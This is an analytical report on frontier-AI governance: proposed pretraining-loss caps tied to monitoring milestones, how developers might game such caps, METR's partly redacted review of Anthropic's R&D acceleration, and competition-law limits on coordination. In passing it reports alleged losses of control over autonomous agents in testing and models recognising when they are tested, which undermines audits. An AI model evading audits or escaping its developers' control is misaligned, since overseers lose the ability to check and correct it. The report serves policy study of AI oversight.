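Lawsuits give developers a reason not to write forecasts down. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In such a case, an internal document that predicted the danger could help prove that the company knew about it. A duty to forecast weakens this incentive, because a company with no forecast on file would be breaking a rule.

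### Common limits based on loss

Under Pachocki's proposal, no developer would train a model below an agreed pretraining loss until the industry reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (checking the reasoning that a model writes out). Pachocki expects today's auditing methods to work less well as the loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

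The proposal relies on the kind of forecast that loss supports best, because a developer can usually predict a run's final loss from smaller runs and so tell beforehand whether the run will cross the line. Deciding where to put the line is harder. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which capabilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so developers would have to choose a level of caution without that knowledge.

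A common limit could weaken the incentive to race, because a developer that stops keeps its place if its rivals stop too. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost". An agreement would spread that burden across developers. But neither of OpenAI's essays, on the pause or on the loss, provides for an outside verifier.

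Kaplan objects that the loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, that developers could game it, and that a cap could push them into riskier training. Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. He used the base models' losses and release dates to predict how his 19 open-weight models scored on Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight systems overall. A cap would therefore at most halve the pace of progress. The 95% interval for the share of the pace that would remain is 35% to 75%.

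Even halving the pace might be optimistic, since developers would put more effort into post-training once it became the only way to improve their models. Ivanov acknowledges this and questions how well his results would apply to the leading closed models. He also points out that halving the pace could still be worthwhile.

The loss would also be easy to game. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A subtler trick would be enough. If a developer arranged for its model to give one correct token in every hundred a probability of only one in a million, this would add about

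$$0.01 \times \ln(10^6) \approx 0.14$$

to the average loss. That is more than the whole fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80, and the developer might be able to repair the damage in post-training. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game, at least if nobody sabotages the loss on purpose. An inspector who could see the loss on each token would probably notice this trick quickly, so the objection is much stronger against self-reported figures than against inspected ones.

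Developers would also keep learning during a pause. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that algorithmic progress would keep accumulating under limits on individual models, and Lorica reports that Anthropic has the same worry. Suppose a limit holds for a year while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. When the limit lifts, each company could train as if it had three times its old hardware, and forecasts based on the trend before the pause would be too low.

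Kaplan prefers to combine several measures with checks by evaluators embedded in the companies and by independent testers. According to The Rupture Brief, he also thinks scrutiny from regulators might deter gaming. This is closer to Pachocki's position than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki's limits would also use "other measurements". The main difference is whether anyone outside the company checks the measurements. Lorica would give at least as much attention to the share of new model development done by AI and to whether monitoring is improving.

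*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. This limit wouldn't require anyone to predict what a particular run will produce, but someone would still have to judge how much a given cut in computing power would slow progress. Because companies could relabel capabilities work as something else, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work escape the limit. They ignore activities that use little computing power. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz sees an advantage in using the loss rather than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

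### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that evaluators can learn a lot inside a company but may be able to share little of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

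METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the company's own capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models might have been better than their scores reflected, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

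Readers can check a little of this themselves. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user had an AI model redraw METR's public chart with different trend lines. If the release of Anthropic's larger Mythos models caused a one-off jump, the later slope is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the earlier one. dprkay concluded that the current rate is probably about double the earlier one, but was closer to one and a half times for much of 2026.

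The result of this exercise depends on the choice of line, and outsiders lack the evidence to choose. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. One Anthropic researcher favoured a rival explanation, but the public text describes it only as a "redacted non-AI factor", so readers can't weigh it. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it wouldn't have settled the matter.

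The access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. Privately, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

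The public wording fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold, which is what a forecaster would most want to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The company and its evaluator looked at much the same evidence and disagreed about whether the early warning should have been triggered.

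Repeated reviews can improve the evidence too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Anthropic's February risk report. METR wrote this version to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. It had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it recommended that the company reframe its staff surveys on AI use, survey more people and offer finer-grained answer choices.

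A company that expects an outsider to read the private version has less to gain from publishing a flattering one. However, Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could decline next time, which gives any evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company it examines. METR's right to disclose that redactions exist offsets this a little, but a legal right of access would do more.

### Forecasts from inside information

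METR mostly estimated how fast Anthropic is improving now. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but nobody can score that kind of forecast. With the same access, forecasters could give probabilities for dated events, such as Anthropic's best score on its index rising by at least 30 points within 12 months. They would sign confidentiality agreements and publish the probabilities without the evidence.

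If outside forecasters could use a developer's internal records, the people making the forecast would not be the people who profit from it, but they would still have the private information that makes developers' forecasts valuable. This arrangement would also be fairly easy to test. A developer could give the forecasters its records up to some past date and ask them to predict the capabilities of models it has trained since then, so the first results would arrive in weeks.

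An AI model could do the same job inside the company's own network. It could update its forecasts every day, and competitors couldn't hire it to get what it had learned. AI agents now forecast about as well as skilled people on public questions, but nobody has shown that they do as well with confidential research data. If the developer used its own model, the conflict of interest would return, because the developer could choose the model's version, its instructions and the records it was given. An outside evaluator would need to set all three in advance.

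The developer would still have a reason to withhold the records that look worst, and published probabilities can reveal secrets. If the published chance of a large jump in capabilities rose from 20% to 90% in a week, rivals would conclude that an experiment had worked. Publishing a month late would reduce this problem, but it would use up much of the warning time when capabilities are advancing quickly.

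Forecasts would be better still if they drew on several companies' data, but competition law makes this harder. US law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay better products could look like one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this danger as a justification for restricting competition.

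Sharing information is less risky than agreeing on a limit, but it can still cause trouble if it helps rivals coordinate. Until 2023, US guidance written for health care, which other industries also followed, described conditions under which the authorities would normally not object. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be at least three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, with none supplying more than a quarter of any published figure. Frontier AI has too few leading developers for this to work well. If three companies publish the average date on which they expect to automate their research, each can use its own answer to work out the average of the other two.

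An evaluator that visits each company separately could avoid most of the competition-law problem by combining the evidence itself and passing none of it on. Companies could also report directly to a government, which involves no agreement between competitors. The EU code lets companies base their estimates on forecasts they produce with other providers, but this doesn't exempt them from competition law. A common limit is harder to arrange through separate evaluations or reports, because it works only if each company knows that the others will stop. Developers would probably need a government to impose the limit or give them explicit legal protection.
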